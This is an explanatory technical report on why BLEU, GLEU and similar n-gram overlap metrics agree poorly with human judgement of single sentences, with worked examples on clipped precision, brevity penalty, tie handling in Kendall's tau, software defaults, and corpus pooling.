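# Why BLEU, GLEU and other n-gram overlap metrics agree poorly with human judgement of single sentences

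## How BLEU works and how a metric is checked against people

BLEU (bilingual evaluation understudy) is a formula for scoring machine translation. A translation scores higher when it shares more short runs of words with human translations of the same source. When researchers compare translation systems by scoring a few hundred sentences together, BLEU can rank the systems in nearly the same order as human judges do. On single sentences, BLEU often gives the higher score to a translation that people consider worse.

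Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002) proposed the metric at IBM in *BLEU*, because human evaluation took weeks or months and developers wanted to see the effect of changes they made daily. They wrote in a footnote that BLEU need only match people "when averaged over a test corpus", not for each sentence. Researchers have since used it well beyond that limit. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* that the organisers of the yearly competition at the Workshop on Machine Translation (WMT) still ran BLEU as a baseline in 2025, on individual passages as well as whole systems. A close relative of BLEU is also used in grammatical error correction (GEC), the task of rewriting a faulty sentence correctly.

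### From shared words to a score

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words. "The cat sat" contains three 1-grams, two 2-grams and one 3-gram. BLEU uses n-grams of one to four words. It compares a candidate, which is the system's output sentence, with one or more references, which are human translations of the same source sentence.

The simplest measure is plain precision, the share of the candidate's words that occur in a reference. Papineni and colleagues show how this fails with a candidate that consists of "the" seven times. One reference reads "The cat is on the mat", the other "There is a cat on the mat". Every word of the candidate occurs in a reference, so its plain precision is 7/7. They fix this by treating a reference word as used up once a candidate word has matched it. "The" occurs twice in the first reference and once in the second. The higher count is the cap, so only two of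 the candidate's seven words count as matches, and its clipped precision is 2/7. For 2-grams it is zero, since neither reference contains "the the".

The count works the same way for longer runs of words. In another of their examples, the candidate has eighteen words and begins "It is a guide to action which ensures that the military". Every word except "obeys" appears in at least one of the three references, so the 1-gram precision is 17/18. The precision is 10/17 for 2-grams, 7/16 for 3-grams and 4/15 for 4-grams. A clumsy translation that starts "It is to insure the troops" scores 8/14 for 1-grams and only 1/13 for 2-grams. Papineni and colleagues treat single-word matches as a sign of adequacy (the translation has the right content) and longer matches as a sign of fluency.

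Four precisions still have to become one number. Because they shrink roughly exponentially as n grows, the 1-gram figure would dominate an ordinary average. BLEU therefore uses the geometric mean, the fourth root of the product, and multiplies it by a brevity penalty, BP:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ to p₄ are the clipped precisions for n-grams of one to four words. For the "guide to action" candidate, the fourth root of 17/18 × 10/17 × 7/16 × 4/15 is about 0.50. The limit is four words because that gave the best correlation with the English-speaking judges in the original experiment, though limits of three and five did about as well.

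The brevity penalty is there because precision alone favours very short output. Against the same three references, the two-word candidate "of the" has a 1-gram precision of 2/2 and a 2-gram precision of 1/1. The usual counterweight to precision is recall, the share of the reference's words that the candidate covers, but recall behaves oddly when there are several references. If they read "I always do", "I invariably do" and "I perpetually do", the candidate with the best recall is "I always invariably perpetually do". Papineni and colleagues chose to compare lengths instead:

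BP = 1 if c > r

BP = exp(1 − r/c) if c ≤ r

In this formula, c is the length of the candidate and r is the length of the reference, or of the reference closest in length if there are several. At equal length the exponent is zero, so the factor is 1. A candidate nine-tenths as long as its reference keeps about 89% of its score, and one that is half as long keeps 37%. The factor does not apply to candidates longer than the reference, because their extra words already lower the precisions. The "guide to action" candidate is as long as one of its references, so its score stays at 0.50.

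That calculation treats one sentence as if it were an entire test set. Normally, a program adds up the clipped matches for every candidate in the test set and divides by the total number of n-grams in those candidates. It also sums the lengths c and r across the test set, then computes a single BLEU score.

A BLEU score lies between 0 and 1, but it is not a percentage of correctness. On a test set of about 500 sentences, one human translator scored 0.3468 against four references and 0.2571 against two. A score is meaningful only in comparison with other scores computed on the same sentences and references.

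### How people judge output

Checking a metric requires human scores, and the way researchers collect them has changed several times. In the original BLEU experiment, ten native English speakers and ten native Chinese speakers rated translations from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good). None was a professional translator, and the English group judged only readability and fluency. The companion paper, *Corpus-based Comprehensive and Diagnostic MT Evaluation* (Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, 2002), reports that the sample contained five translations of each of 50 source sentences.

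WMT also began with five-point scales, in 2006. From 2008 to 2016 its official method was ranking, in which a judge puts several outputs for one source sentence in order (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021, *Experts, Errors, and Context*). Researchers then break each ranking into pairs, so an ordering of four outputs yields six comparisons. GEC researchers borrowed this procedure. Expected Wins is one way to turn the pairs into a score for a system. *A Reassessment of Reference-Based Grammatical Error Correction Metrics* (Chollampatt and Ng, 2018) describes it as the probability that the system beats a randomly chosen rival on a randomly chosen sentence, with ties left out.

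In 2017 WMT replaced ranking with direct assessment, in which a rater scores each translation from 0 to 100, mainly for how well it preserves the meaning. The organisers may rescale each rater's scores to correct for strict and lenient raters. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (2025), which describes two of Google's WMT entries, notes that most of these raters were not experts.

A third approach is to have annotators mark errors instead of rating their overall impression. Under Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), professional translators highlight each error and label its category and severity. Each error adds points to the score, so lower is better. In Freitag and colleagues' scheme, a major error adds 5 points, a minor one adds 1, a minor punctuation error adds 0.1, and a passage too garbled to analyse adds 25. A translation with one major and two ordinary minor errors thus scores 7. In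 Error Span Annotation (ESA), which WMT introduced in 2024, annotators mark error spans and their severity but no category, then set an overall score from 0 to 100 themselves. The 2026 evaluation used ESA, and *In the Blind* (2026) reports 102,060 annotation items and 561,481 marked errors across 48 systems.

The method people use to rate translations can change the ranking. When Freitag and colleagues had professional translators re-rate output from WMT's 2020 competition under MQM, one of three human translations into German rose from last to third among the ten human and machine translations ranked. A metric that agreed with the first ratings of that translation would have disagreed with the second.

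### Putting a number on agreement

The simplest statistic for comparing the human and metric scores of a set of translations or systems is Pearson's correlation, r. It is the covariance of the two sets of scores divided by the product of their standard deviations, and it reaches 1 when the plotted scores lie exactly on a rising line. Because r depends on the sizes of the scores, a single extreme case can inflate it. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) gives a constructed example in which adding one outlier brought r to 0.99, while a measure of ordering gave 0.82.

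Spearman's correlation, ρ, uses ranks in place of scores. If d is the difference between a system's rank by metric and its rank by people, and q is the number of systems, then with no ties

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (q × (q² − 1))

A metric can have a perfect Spearman correlation even if its scores bunch together at one end of the scale, as long as they are in the right order.

The usual measure of agreement for single sentences has been Kendall's tau, which is calculated from pairs of translations. A pair is concordant if the metric and the human judges prefer the same translation, and discordant if they prefer opposite ones. Tau is the number of concordant pairs minus the number of discordant pairs, divided by the number of pairs compared. It ranges from −1 to 1, and random guessing gives a value of about 0.

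Ties are where this gets untidy. Suppose judges compare five pairs of translations and have a clear favourite in each. The metric gives the higher score to the judges' favourite in three pairs and to the other translation in one pair. In the fifth pair it gives both translations the same score. Deutsch and colleagues list the formulas that WMT used over the years, and three of them give three different results here:

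| Years of use at WMT | What happens to the metric's tie | Calculation | Tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–2012, 2017–2020 | It counts as a disagreement | (3 − 1 − 1) / 5 | 0.2 |
| 2014–2016 | It counts only in the total | (3 − 1) / 5 | 0.4 |
| 2013 | It drops out | (3 − 1) / 4 | 0.5 |

The metric and the judges are the same in all of these rows. Anyone comparing a sentence-level tau from 2013 with one from 2018 has to allow for this before drawing conclusions about progress.

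Judges can also tie, and all three formulas ignore pairs in which they do. This discards a lot of evidence when the translations are good. In the English–German data from 2022, 53% of the pairs had equal MQM scores, mostly because neither translation contained an error. Chollampatt and Ng faced the same problem in GEC, where many systems produce similar corrections, and reported one version of tau that excludes human ties and another that counts a human tie as agreement if the metric also gives a tie.

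Deutsch and colleagues proposed replacing tau with pairwise accuracy, the share of all pairs that a metric correctly orders or correctly scores as tied. The five-pair example scores 3/5, or 0.6. They also added tie calibration, which introduces ties into the scores of metrics that almost never produce them, so that these metrics are not at a disadvantage. The same performance looks better as an accuracy than as a tau. When there are no ties, tau equals twice the accuracy minus one, so an accuracy of 0.6 corresponds to a tau of 0.2.

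The methods for checking metrics against human judgement are still changing. For comparing whole systems, *Mind Which Bird You Favour* (2026) describes a shift from Pearson's r to pairwise accuracy and then to soft pairwise accuracy, which also accounts for how statistically certain the difference between two systems is. For single passages, *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) proposed correlating differences in score between pairs of translations. WMT adopted a statistic of that kind in 2026, according to *Hy-MT3* (2026), a paper on a family of translation models. IWSLT's *Speech Translation Metrics track*, a 2026 competition on spoken-language translation, kept a version of Kendall's tau.

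### Systems and sentences

Researchers can use all these statistics to answer two different questions, depending on which scores they compare. The translations can be arranged in a grid with a column for each translation system and a row for each source sentence. For a system-level correlation, researchers reduce each column to one human score, usually the average, and one metric score, then correlate the two sets of scores. The number of data points is the number of systems.

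A sentence-level correlation, which much of the literature calls segment-level, uses the individual cells. WMT has mostly compared translations within a row and then averaged over the rows, which measures how well the metric ranks translations of the same sentence. Researchers can also pool all the cells or work within one column at a time, but those results depend partly on how well the metric separates easy source sentences from hard ones. In 2025 the WMT organisers used longer passages that resemble paragraphs, so a recent "segment" may contain several sentences.

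BLEU's reputation comes from system-level correlations with human judgement. Papineni and colleagues found a Pearson correlation of 0.99 with the English-speaking judges and 0.96 with the Chinese-speaking ones. Each figure was calculated from only five data points: three commercial translation programs with BLEU scores between 0.05 and 0.09, and two human translators at 0.19 and 0.26. A high Pearson correlation is not hard to get when the gap between the groups is so wide. Still, the result also held on a second data set. The companion paper found a correlation of 0.98 for translation from Arabic, again with five systems, two of them human.

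The correlation is much weaker on individual sentences. *GLEU* (Mutton, Dras and colleagues, 2007) cites earlier work in which BLEU's correlation with human judgements was 0.25, while the lowest correlation between any two human judges was 0.46. Since people also disagree about single sentences, a correlation below 1 is not entirely due to flaws in the metric. But BLEU's correlation was well below even that of the two judges who agreed least.

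Researchers often report system-level and sentence-level results using different statistics, which makes the gap between them easy to misread. Lavie and colleagues reported that BLEU scored 0.770 for systems and 0.543 for segments in the 2025 competition. The first score is a soft pairwise accuracy and the second is a pairwise accuracy after tie calibration, so the difference between them is not meaningful.

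### Three metrics called GLEU

Three unrelated metrics share the name GLEU. Mutton and colleagues used it to stand for "GrammaticaLity Evaluation Utility". Their metric estimates a sentence's fluency from the output of three grammatical parsers, without a reference, so it has little in common with BLEU beyond the name.

*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) reused the name GLEU for a different metric. Google's team was training a translation model by rewarding it for good individual sentences, found BLEU unsuitable for this, and built a simpler n-gram score. This report calls that score Google-GLEU.

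The third comes from *Ground Truth for Grammatical Error Correction Metrics* (Napoles, Sakaguchi and colleagues, 2015), which expanded the name as "Generalized Language Evaluation Understanding". It adapts BLEU to GEC by using the uncorrected source sentence as well as the reference. In this report, GLEU on its own always means this metric. *GLEU Without Tuning* (Napoles, Sakaguchi and colleagues, 2016) revised the formula and advised against further use of the original. The survey *Grammatical Error Correction* (2022) warns that researchers often cite the 2015 paper for scores they computed with the 2016 formula.

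## What the BLEU formula does to a single sentence

For example, two candidates might be scored against the reference "the meeting was moved to friday". Candidate A, "the meeting was shifted to friday", means the same as the reference, while candidate B, "the meeting was moved to monday", gives the wrong day. Each candidate has six words and differs from the reference in one of them.

| | A: "… was shifted to friday" | B: "… was moved to monday" |
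|---|---|---|
| 1-gram precision | 5/6 | 5/6 |
| 2-gram precision | 3/5 | 4/5 |
| 3-gram precision | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| 4-gram precision | 0/3 | 2/3 |
| Brevity penalty | 1 | 1 |
| BLEU | 0 | 0.76 |

Both candidates are as long as the reference, so the brevity penalty affects neither. They also tie on single words, with five out of six correct, but differ on longer n-grams. "Shifted" is the fourth word of A, so it causes mismatches in two of the five 2-grams, three of the four 3-grams and all three 4-grams. "Monday" is the last word of B, so it causes only one mismatch at each length. B's four precisions multiply to 1/3, and the fourth root of 1/3 gives a score of about 0.76. A has no matching 4-grams, so its precisions multiply to zero and the faithful translation gets the lowest possible score.

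### Why one zero wipes out the rest

Taking logarithms turns the geometric mean into an ordinary average, which makes the effect easier to see. Papineni and colleagues give this version of the formula themselves:

log BLEU = min(1 − r/c, 0) + (log p₁ + log p₂ + log p₃ + log p₄) / 4

The first term, the brevity penalty, is zero here for both candidates. The natural logarithms of B's precisions are −0.18, −0.22, −0.29 and −0.41, which average −0.27 and give a BLEU score of 0.76. A's first three logarithms are −0.18, −0.51 and −1.39, but its fourth is the logarithm of zero, which is minus infinity. This makes the average minus infinity too, so A's BLEU score is zero despite its five correct words and three correct 2-grams. Chen and Cherry (2014), in *A Systematic Comparison of Smoothing Techniques for Sentence-Level BLEU*, attribute BLEU's poor agreement with people on single sentences to the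 geometric mean.

Papineni and colleagues call the geometric mean "harsh" in a footnote because of what happens when a precision is zero, but they expected this to be extremely rare in a test set of reasonable size. It is common in single sentences, because a 4-gram can match only where four correct words stand in a row. Suppose a candidate follows the reference except for w wrong words. These split the sentence into at most w + 1 correct stretches, and if no stretch is longer than three words, no 4-gram matches. This can happen in any sentence of up to 4w + 3 words. One wrong word can be enough in a sentence of seven words, and two in a sentence of eleven. With three wrong words, a fifteen-word sentence can have a BLEU score of 0 even though the other twelve words are correct and in the correct order.

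Many different sentences score zero, so a zero also doesn't show how bad a translation is. The clumsy translation that begins "It is to insure the troops" scores 0 because it shares no 3-gram or 4-gram with its references. *Source code for nltk.translate.bleu_score* (Lee, Li and colleagues), the BLEU module of NLTK, a widely used Python toolkit, gives it as an example of a zero score. Candidate A also scores 0, as does a candidate that consists of "the" seven times. *Optimizing for Sentence-Level BLEU+1 Yields Short Translations* (Nakov, Guzmán and Vogel, 2012) objects to this in tuning, where an algorithm adjusts a translation system by comparing the scores of alternative outputs. Without a 4-gram match, an output that shares 1-grams, 2-grams and 3-grams with the reference scores the same as one that shares nothing, so the algorithm has no basis for preferring it.

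Precisions that are low but above zero cause a milder version of the same problem. Song, Cohn and Specia (2013), in *BLEU Deconstructed*, point out that very low counts of longer n-grams affect the score disproportionately. A twenty-word candidate contains seventeen 4-grams. If two of them match instead of one, the 4-gram precision doubles and BLEU is multiplied by 2^(1/4), a rise of 19%. Doubling the 1-gram precision, from ten matching words to all twenty, would also raise BLEU by 19% if the other precisions stayed the same. One extra 4-gram match can thus raise BLEU as much as ten extra matching words, and it may depend on whether the translator happened to write "of the" or "in the".

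Soon after BLEU appeared, Doddington (2002) pointed out in *Automatic Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality Using N-gram Co-Occurrence Statistics* that its geometric mean responds equally to proportional changes at every n-gram length, so the rare matches of long n-grams can add a lot of noise. Doddington suggested an arithmetic average instead and built one into a rival metric for NIST, the US standards institute. Banerjee and Lavie (2005), who introduced another rival in *METEOR*, wrote that sentence-level BLEU scores "can be meaningless" because the geometric mean is zero whenever any n-gram length has no matches.

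With an arithmetic mean, A no longer scores zero, but its four precisions average only 0.42, while those of B, the wrong translation, average 0.76. Smoothing, which replaces a zero match count with a small positive number, also raises A's score but does not change the longer matches that put B ahead. The zero therefore increases B's lead but does not cause it.

### A short sentence has few possible scores

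A candidate of c words contains c − 3 four-grams. A six-word candidate has three, so its four-gram precision can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. For a twenty-word candidate, the precision changes in steps of 1/17.

The final score is coarse as well. Consider every six-word candidate that differs from "the meeting was moved to friday" only by having other words in some of the six places, with none of the substitutes taken from the reference. Each place is either right or wrong, which gives 64 patterns. Only eight of them contain four correct words in a row, and the other 56 score zero. The eight share four values:

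| Correct words | Number of patterns | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| All six | 1 | 1 |
| Five in a row | 2 | 0.76 |
| Four in a row, plus one separate word | 2 | 0.54 |
| Four in a row and no others | 3 | 0.51 |

No score falls between 0 and 0.51. Candidate A, with five correct words, scores 0, while "the meeting was moved" followed by two words of nonsense scores 0.51. Reordered words, repeated words and other lengths add more possible scores, but the gaps remain large. A person who scores translations from 0 to 100 can easily separate a good paraphrase from a garbled sentence with the same BLEU score. When researchers compute Kendall's tau, these equal BLEU scores are ties, which WMT counted as disagreements in many years.

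Small denominators can also push scores up. The four-word candidate "the meeting was moved" contains only one 4-gram, which matches, so its 4-gram precision is 1/1. Chen and Cherry raise the general concern that short translations may have inflated precisions because they contain so few n-grams.

A candidate of fewer than four words has no 4-grams. If the reference is "see you friday" and the candidate is identical, the first three precisions are 3/3, 2/2 and 1/1, and the fourth is 0/0. The formula does not define a score for this perfect translation, so every program that computes BLEU needs its own rule for this case.

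sacrebleu's *bleu.py*, the source file of a program that many researchers use to compute BLEU, contains a setting for this case called effective order. It is off by default, and the perfect three-word translation then scores 0. The program's default smoothing does not help, because the loop that computes the precisions stops when it meets an n-gram length with no n-grams, before it reaches the smoothing step. With effective order switched on, the program averages only over the lengths that the candidate has, here one to three, and the translation gets full marks. A warning recommends the setting to anyone who scores single sentences.

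In the code, effective order leaves out an n-gram length only when the candidate contains no n-grams of that length. The setting is described in the file's documentation as leaving out lengths "for which precision is 0", which would also give candidate A a nonzero score, since its first three precisions have a geometric mean of 0.5. But A contains three 4-grams, none of which match, so its unsmoothed score is 0 with effective order on or off. The candidate "see you monday", scored against "see you friday", has one 3-gram, which does not match, so only smoothing can raise its score above 0.

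Lee and colleagues handle the problem differently in NLTK. Their code sets the number of 4-grams to at least 1, which turns 0/0 into 0/1. It then replaces the zero precision with the smallest ordinary positive number the computer can store, so that the logarithm exists. The perfect three-word translation then scores about 10⁻⁷⁷. An option called auto_reweigh spreads the weights over the available lengths and restores the score to 1, but this too is off by default. Anyone who runs either program with the default settings on short sentences, such as greetings, headings or answers to questions, will therefore find perfect translations at the bottom of the list.

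The problem gets worse as the maximum n-gram length increases. Lin and Och (2004), in *ORANGE*, tested a version of BLEU that uses n-grams of up to twelve words on eight Chinese–English systems. Its scores for the systems had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with human ratings of fluency, level with the best metric they compared. Yet, as they note, this version gives zero to every candidate shorter than twelve words, so a large share of the systems' sentences can get the same useless score even though the metric ranks the systems well by fluency.

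### The cost of a wrong word depends on its place

Candidates A and B match the same number of single words, so their scores differ only because of the wrong word's position. A word in the middle of a long sentence belongs to one 1-gram, two 2-grams, three 3-grams and four 4-grams, so if it is wrong, all ten fail to match. The first or last word belongs to only one n-gram of each length, so an error there makes only four fail.

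In a ten-word candidate, one wrong word at the end leaves precisions of 9/10, 8/9, 7/8 and 6/7. Most of the terms cancel when they are multiplied, leaving 6/10, and BLEU is the fourth root of that, 0.88. If the wrong word is the fifth, the precisions are 9/10, 7/9, 5/8 and 3/7, and BLEU is 0.66. The same calculation for other places and lengths gives these scores:

| Place of the one wrong word | 6 words | 10 words | 20 words |
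|---|---|---|---|
| First or last | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Second, or second from the end | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Third, or third from the end | 0 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| Further in | no such place | 0.66 | 0.86 |

The differences shrink as sentences get longer, but even in a very long sentence, a wrong word in the middle lowers the score about two and a half times as much as one at the end. A word in the middle is part of one unigram, two bigrams, three trigrams and four 4-grams, an average of two and a half, while the last word is part of only one of each.

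None of this depends on meaning. A run of matched words is some evidence that a sentence reads well, but "the meeting was shifted to friday" is as fluent as the reference. None of its 4-grams match because the substituted word is near the middle of a short sentence.

The effect can just as easily favour the better translation. Let the reference be "on friday the meeting was cancelled". The candidate "on friday the meeting was scrapped" keeps the meaning and changes only the last word, so it scores 0.76. The candidate "on monday the meeting was cancelled" gets the day wrong, which changes the second word, and scores 0.54. BLEU ranks this pair correctly for the same reason that it ranks the first pair incorrectly. Whether it scores a harmless synonym above a serious error can depend on which is closer to the edge of the sentence.

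When a sentence has several errors, BLEU also depends on how far apart they are. Two adjacent wrong words in the middle of a twenty-word candidate share many of the n-grams they spoil, and BLEU is 0.80. If at least three correct words separate them, and both are well inside the sentence, they spoil separate n-grams and BLEU falls to 0.71. A mistranslated two-word name therefore lowers BLEU less than two small changes of wording in different parts of the sentence, even if readers would mind the name much more.

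### Missing words and surplus words

In all the earlier examples with a wrong word, the candidate was as long as the reference. When the candidate is shorter, BLEU multiplies the score by the brevity penalty, exp(1 − r/c). If exactly one word is missing, c = r − 1 and the penalty is exp(−1/(r − 1)), which depends strongly on the length of the reference. The last column below gives the milder factor that Doddington chose for the NIST metric, discussed after the table.

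| Length of reference | BLEU's factor for one missing word | NIST's factor |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| 6 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 30 | 0.97 | 0.995 |

When a translation is one word shorter than its reference, the brevity penalty lowers its score by 3% if the reference has thirty words and by 28% if it has four. A three-word translation contains no 4-gram, so in the second case the penalty matters only in a program that has a special rule for short candidates. Papineni and colleagues computed the penalty over the whole test set because applying it to each sentence would punish small deviations in short sentences harshly. This allowed individual sentences some freedom, which is lost when BLEU scores one sentence at a time.

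Doddington made the NIST length penalty gentler on small differences because harmless variation in length was adding noise to the scores. The penalty uses the square of the logarithm of the length ratio, and Doddington set its strength so that a candidate two-thirds as long as the reference keeps half its score. Under BLEU's penalty, the same candidate would keep 61%. NIST is therefore stricter than BLEU on large omissions, which in the very shortest sentences can mean a single missing word.

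Surplus words cost a candidate only through its precisions. In the meeting example, missing and surplus words lead to the following scores:

| Candidate | Precisions | Brevity penalty | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| the meeting was moved to | 5/5, 4/4, 3/3, 2/2 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| the meeting was moved to friday instead | 6/7, 5/6, 4/5, 3/4 | 1 | 0.81 |
| the meeting was to friday | 5/5, 3/4, 1/3, 0/2 | 0.82 | 0 |
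| the meeting was later moved to friday | 6/7, 4/6, 2/5, 0/4 | 1 | 0 |

The first candidate ends before the day, yet it scores highest of the four, above even candidate B, which at least names a day. One missing word at the end lowers the score by almost the same amount as one extra word there, but the missing word does so through the brevity penalty and the extra word through the n-gram precisions. The position of the error matters here too, because leaving out "moved" or inserting "later" in the middle of the sentence leaves no matching 4-gram, and the score is zero.

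When the difference in length is large, BLEU penalizes missing words more than extra ones. A candidate that stops halfway through a ten-word reference scores 0.37, but one that contains the whole reference followed by five unrelated words scores 0.63. This asymmetry may be reasonable, since leaving out half of the content is often worse than adding material. But it results from two unrelated formulas, and nobody fitted it to human judgements of omissions and additions.

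In their companion paper, Papineni and colleagues call the brevity penalty "a recall on length". They reasoned that a one-word candidate must be bad if every reference has ten words or more, and the penalty cuts such a candidate's score to about 0.01% of what it would otherwise be. For less extreme cases, Banerjee and Lavie argue that the penalty does not make up for the missing recall. Song and colleagues also list it among BLEU's weaknesses.

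With one reference, recall differs from precision only when the candidate and reference differ in length. At equal lengths, both divide the same number of matches by the same total, so candidates A and B would gain nothing from a switch to recall. "The meeting was moved to friday instead" is longer than the reference and contains all of its n-grams, so its recall is 1 at all four n-gram lengths. The fragment "the meeting was moved to" has recalls of 5/6, 4/5, 3/4 and 2/3, with a geometric mean of 0.76. The complete sentence therefore scores much higher on recall, although the fragment scores slightly higher on BLEU.

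With several references, the brevity penalty also depends on the reference lengths, which have little to do with what the candidate leaves out. Lee and colleagues include a test with a seven-word candidate and references of eleven and eight words. The closest reference has eight words, so the penalty factor is 0.87. When they add references of six and seven words, the factor rises to 1, though the candidate may still be missing the same content. If two references are equally close, their program and sacrebleu both use the shorter one, so a twelve-word candidate with references of eleven and thirteen words gets no penalty.

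Adding recall would correct the comparison between the fragment and the complete sentence, but it would not distinguish an important omission from a trivial one. The output "meeting was moved to friday" lacks only the article, while "the meeting was moved to" lacks the day. Both consist of five consecutive words of the reference, so they have the same recall at every n-gram length, and both have a BLEU score of 0.82.

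## Pooling counts over a corpus: what it hides and what it distorts

Papineni and colleagues, who designed BLEU, wrote in 2002 that its scores for single sentences "will often vary from human judgments". In their example, a system produces the fluent phrase "East Asian economy", but every reference reads "economy of East Asia". Two of the three words match, but none of the longer n-grams do, so BLEU marks down a good translation.

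Papineni and colleagues expected chance mismatches with the references to cancel out over a large test set. BLEU treats all systems alike, so each one runs the same risk of choosing a phrase that the references lack. They also assumed that several translators with different styles would write the references, so that one person's habits would not decide which phrases match. They relied on a large test set to deal with zero precisions and harsh length penalties too, a principle they summed up as "quantity leads to quality".

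The weakness on single sentences is therefore a limit that the designers stated from the start. The condition about translators, however, has not always been met. Freitag, Mathur and colleagues (2023), in *Results of WMT23 Metrics Shared Task*, report that a single translator wrote the entire Chinese–English reference for that year's competition.

Papineni and colleagues also tested how much the scores depend on the choice of sentences by splitting their 500 sentences into 20 blocks of 25 and computing BLEU for each block. For all five systems, the mean over the blocks was within about 0.003 of the score for the whole set. The two best machine systems had block means of 0.090 and 0.081, and a paired t-test gave t = 3.4, good evidence of a real difference. But the same figures imply that the gap between these two systems had a standard deviation of about 0.012 from block to block, larger than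 the gap itself. If the gaps were roughly normally distributed, the weaker system would have come out ahead on about one block in five, so even 25 sentences were too few to rank the two systems reliably.

### Adding up two sentences

The two candidates for "the meeting was moved to friday" show how pooling affects a zero count. Candidate A replaces "moved" with "shifted", and candidate B replaces "friday" with "monday".

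| | A | B | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-gram precision | 5/6 | 5/6 | 10/12 |
| 2-gram precision | 3/5 | 4/5 | 7/10 |
| 3-gram precision | 1/4 | 3/4 | 4/8 |
| 4-gram precision | 0/3 | 2/3 | 2/6 |
| BLEU | 0 | 0.76 | 0.56 |

The mean of the two sentence scores is 0.38, well below the pooled score of 0.56. Because the candidates are equally long, each pooled precision is the average of the two sentence precisions. Pooling therefore averages the precisions before taking the geometric mean, whereas the mean sentence score is calculated in the opposite order. The geometric mean is more sensitive to low values than to high ones, so the pooled score can never be lower than the mean sentence score when all candidates have the same length and none incurs a brevity penalty.

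The pooled score does not show that one of the two sentences scored zero. Pooling also doesn't correct BLEU's preference for the wrong translation, which other sentences have to offset. Suppose one system writes A and, for the reference "on friday the meeting was cancelled", writes "on friday the meeting was scrapped". A second system writes B and "on monday the meeting was cancelled". The first system keeps the meaning both times, and the second gets the day wrong both times. The faithful system loses the first comparison by 0 to 0.76 and wins the second by 0.76 to 0.54. Its pooled score is 0.56 and the other system's is 0.65, so the worse system is still ahead after two sentences, although the accidental effects of word position have begun to cancel, as Papineni and colleagues hoped.

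Errors in length can also cancel out when sentences are pooled. "The meeting was moved to" is one word too short and scores 0.82 on its own. "The meeting was moved to friday instead" is one word too long and scores 0.81. Together they have twelve words, as many as their two references, so the extra "instead" offsets the missing "friday" and no brevity penalty applies. The pooled precisions are 11/12, 9/10, 7/8 and 5/6, which give a BLEU score of 0.88, higher than either sentence scores alone.

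### Why agreement rises with the number of sentences

A small model explains how a metric can be nearly useless on single sentences and still rank systems well. Suppose that each system has a true quality, which has a variance of 1 across systems. The human score for one of its sentences is this quality plus an error, and so is the metric's score. Both errors have a variance of 9 and are independent of each other and of the quality. Each score then has a variance of 1 + 9 = 10. The two scores have only the quality in common, so their covariance is 1 and their Pearson correlation is

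r = 1 / √(10 × 10) = 0.10

Taking the mean over k sentences leaves the quality as it is but divides the variance of each error by k:

r = 1 / (1 + 9/k)

| Sentences per system | Correlation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.53 |
| 25 | 0.74 |
| 100 | 0.92 |
| 500 | 0.98 |

The two averages contain less noise in the last row than in the first, but the metric is no better. Pooled BLEU is not exactly an average, but it adds up matches over many sentences, so independent errors partly cancel in much the same way. In the 2023 competition, Freitag and colleagues found that BLEU's correlation with human judgement was 0.192 on individual English–German passages and 0.917 on whole systems.

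Some of the disagreement in this model comes from error in the human scores. Without that error, the correlation on single sentences would rise from 0.10 to 1/√10, or 0.32, so most of the shortfall would remain.

### When the errors do not cancel

Averaging removes only the errors that differ at random from sentence to sentence. A metric may also favour one kind of system, for instance because that system's output resembles the references in style. Suppose the metric adds a fixed bonus or penalty to every sentence from a given system, and this bias is unrelated to quality and has a variance of 1 across systems. The correlation on single sentences barely changes, from 0.100 to 0.095, but on means of 500 sentences it drops from 0.98 to 0.70. Adding more sentences cannot raise it above 1/√2, or about 0.71, because every sentence from a system carries the same bias.

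If the bias favours worse systems, the system-level correlation can even become negative. PrismSrc, a metric in the 2023 competition, uses no reference and scores a translation by the probability that a multilingual translation model assigns to it, given the source. Its correlation with human scores was 0.425 on English–German passages, more than twice BLEU's, but −0.327 on whole systems. Freitag and colleagues calculated the first figure from the scores of all systems and passages together, so part of it may come from separating easy source passages from hard ones, which doesn't help rank systems.

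BLEU is biased towards systems whose developers tuned them to maximise it. In *Introduction to China's CWMT2008 Machine Translation Evaluation*, Zhao, Xie and colleagues compared statistical systems, which learn from translated text, with systems built on hand-written rules. In Chinese–English news translation, the best statistical system by BLEU scored 0.281, and one of the rule-based systems scored 0.228. But human judges rated the rule-based system higher for adequacy, at 3.7 out of 5 against 3.0, and rated the two almost equally for fluency. They rated only 20 sentences, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The statistical system's output was also only 21,524 words long, while the shortest of the four references had 25,222.

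### Higher scores for worse translations

Random errors and biases would affect any metric, but pooling adds its own problem because each sentence's contribution to the score depends on all the others. *Decomposability of Translation Metrics for Improved Evaluation and Efficient Algorithms* (Chiang, DeNeefe and colleagues, 2008) describes sentence-level decomposability, a property that BLEU lacks. A metric has this property if improving one sentence always raises the test set's score and making one worse always lowers it.

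When counts are pooled, deleting a faithful translation can raise BLEU, even in a corpus of three sentences. Suppose each sentence has a six-word reference. The system outputs candidate A, which is the faithful translation, candidate B, and a third candidate that contains its whole reference followed by six unrelated words. The output has 24 words and the references have 18, so there is no brevity penalty, and pooled BLEU is 0.49. If the system replaces A with an empty line, the output still has 18 words, so there is still no penalty. Precision falls slightly for single words and 2-grams but rises for longer n-grams, because A had few long matches. BLEU rises to 0.52.

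Chiang and colleagues encountered three versions of this problem in their own work, each when comparing variants of the same system. BLEU's defenders consider such comparisons its safest use.

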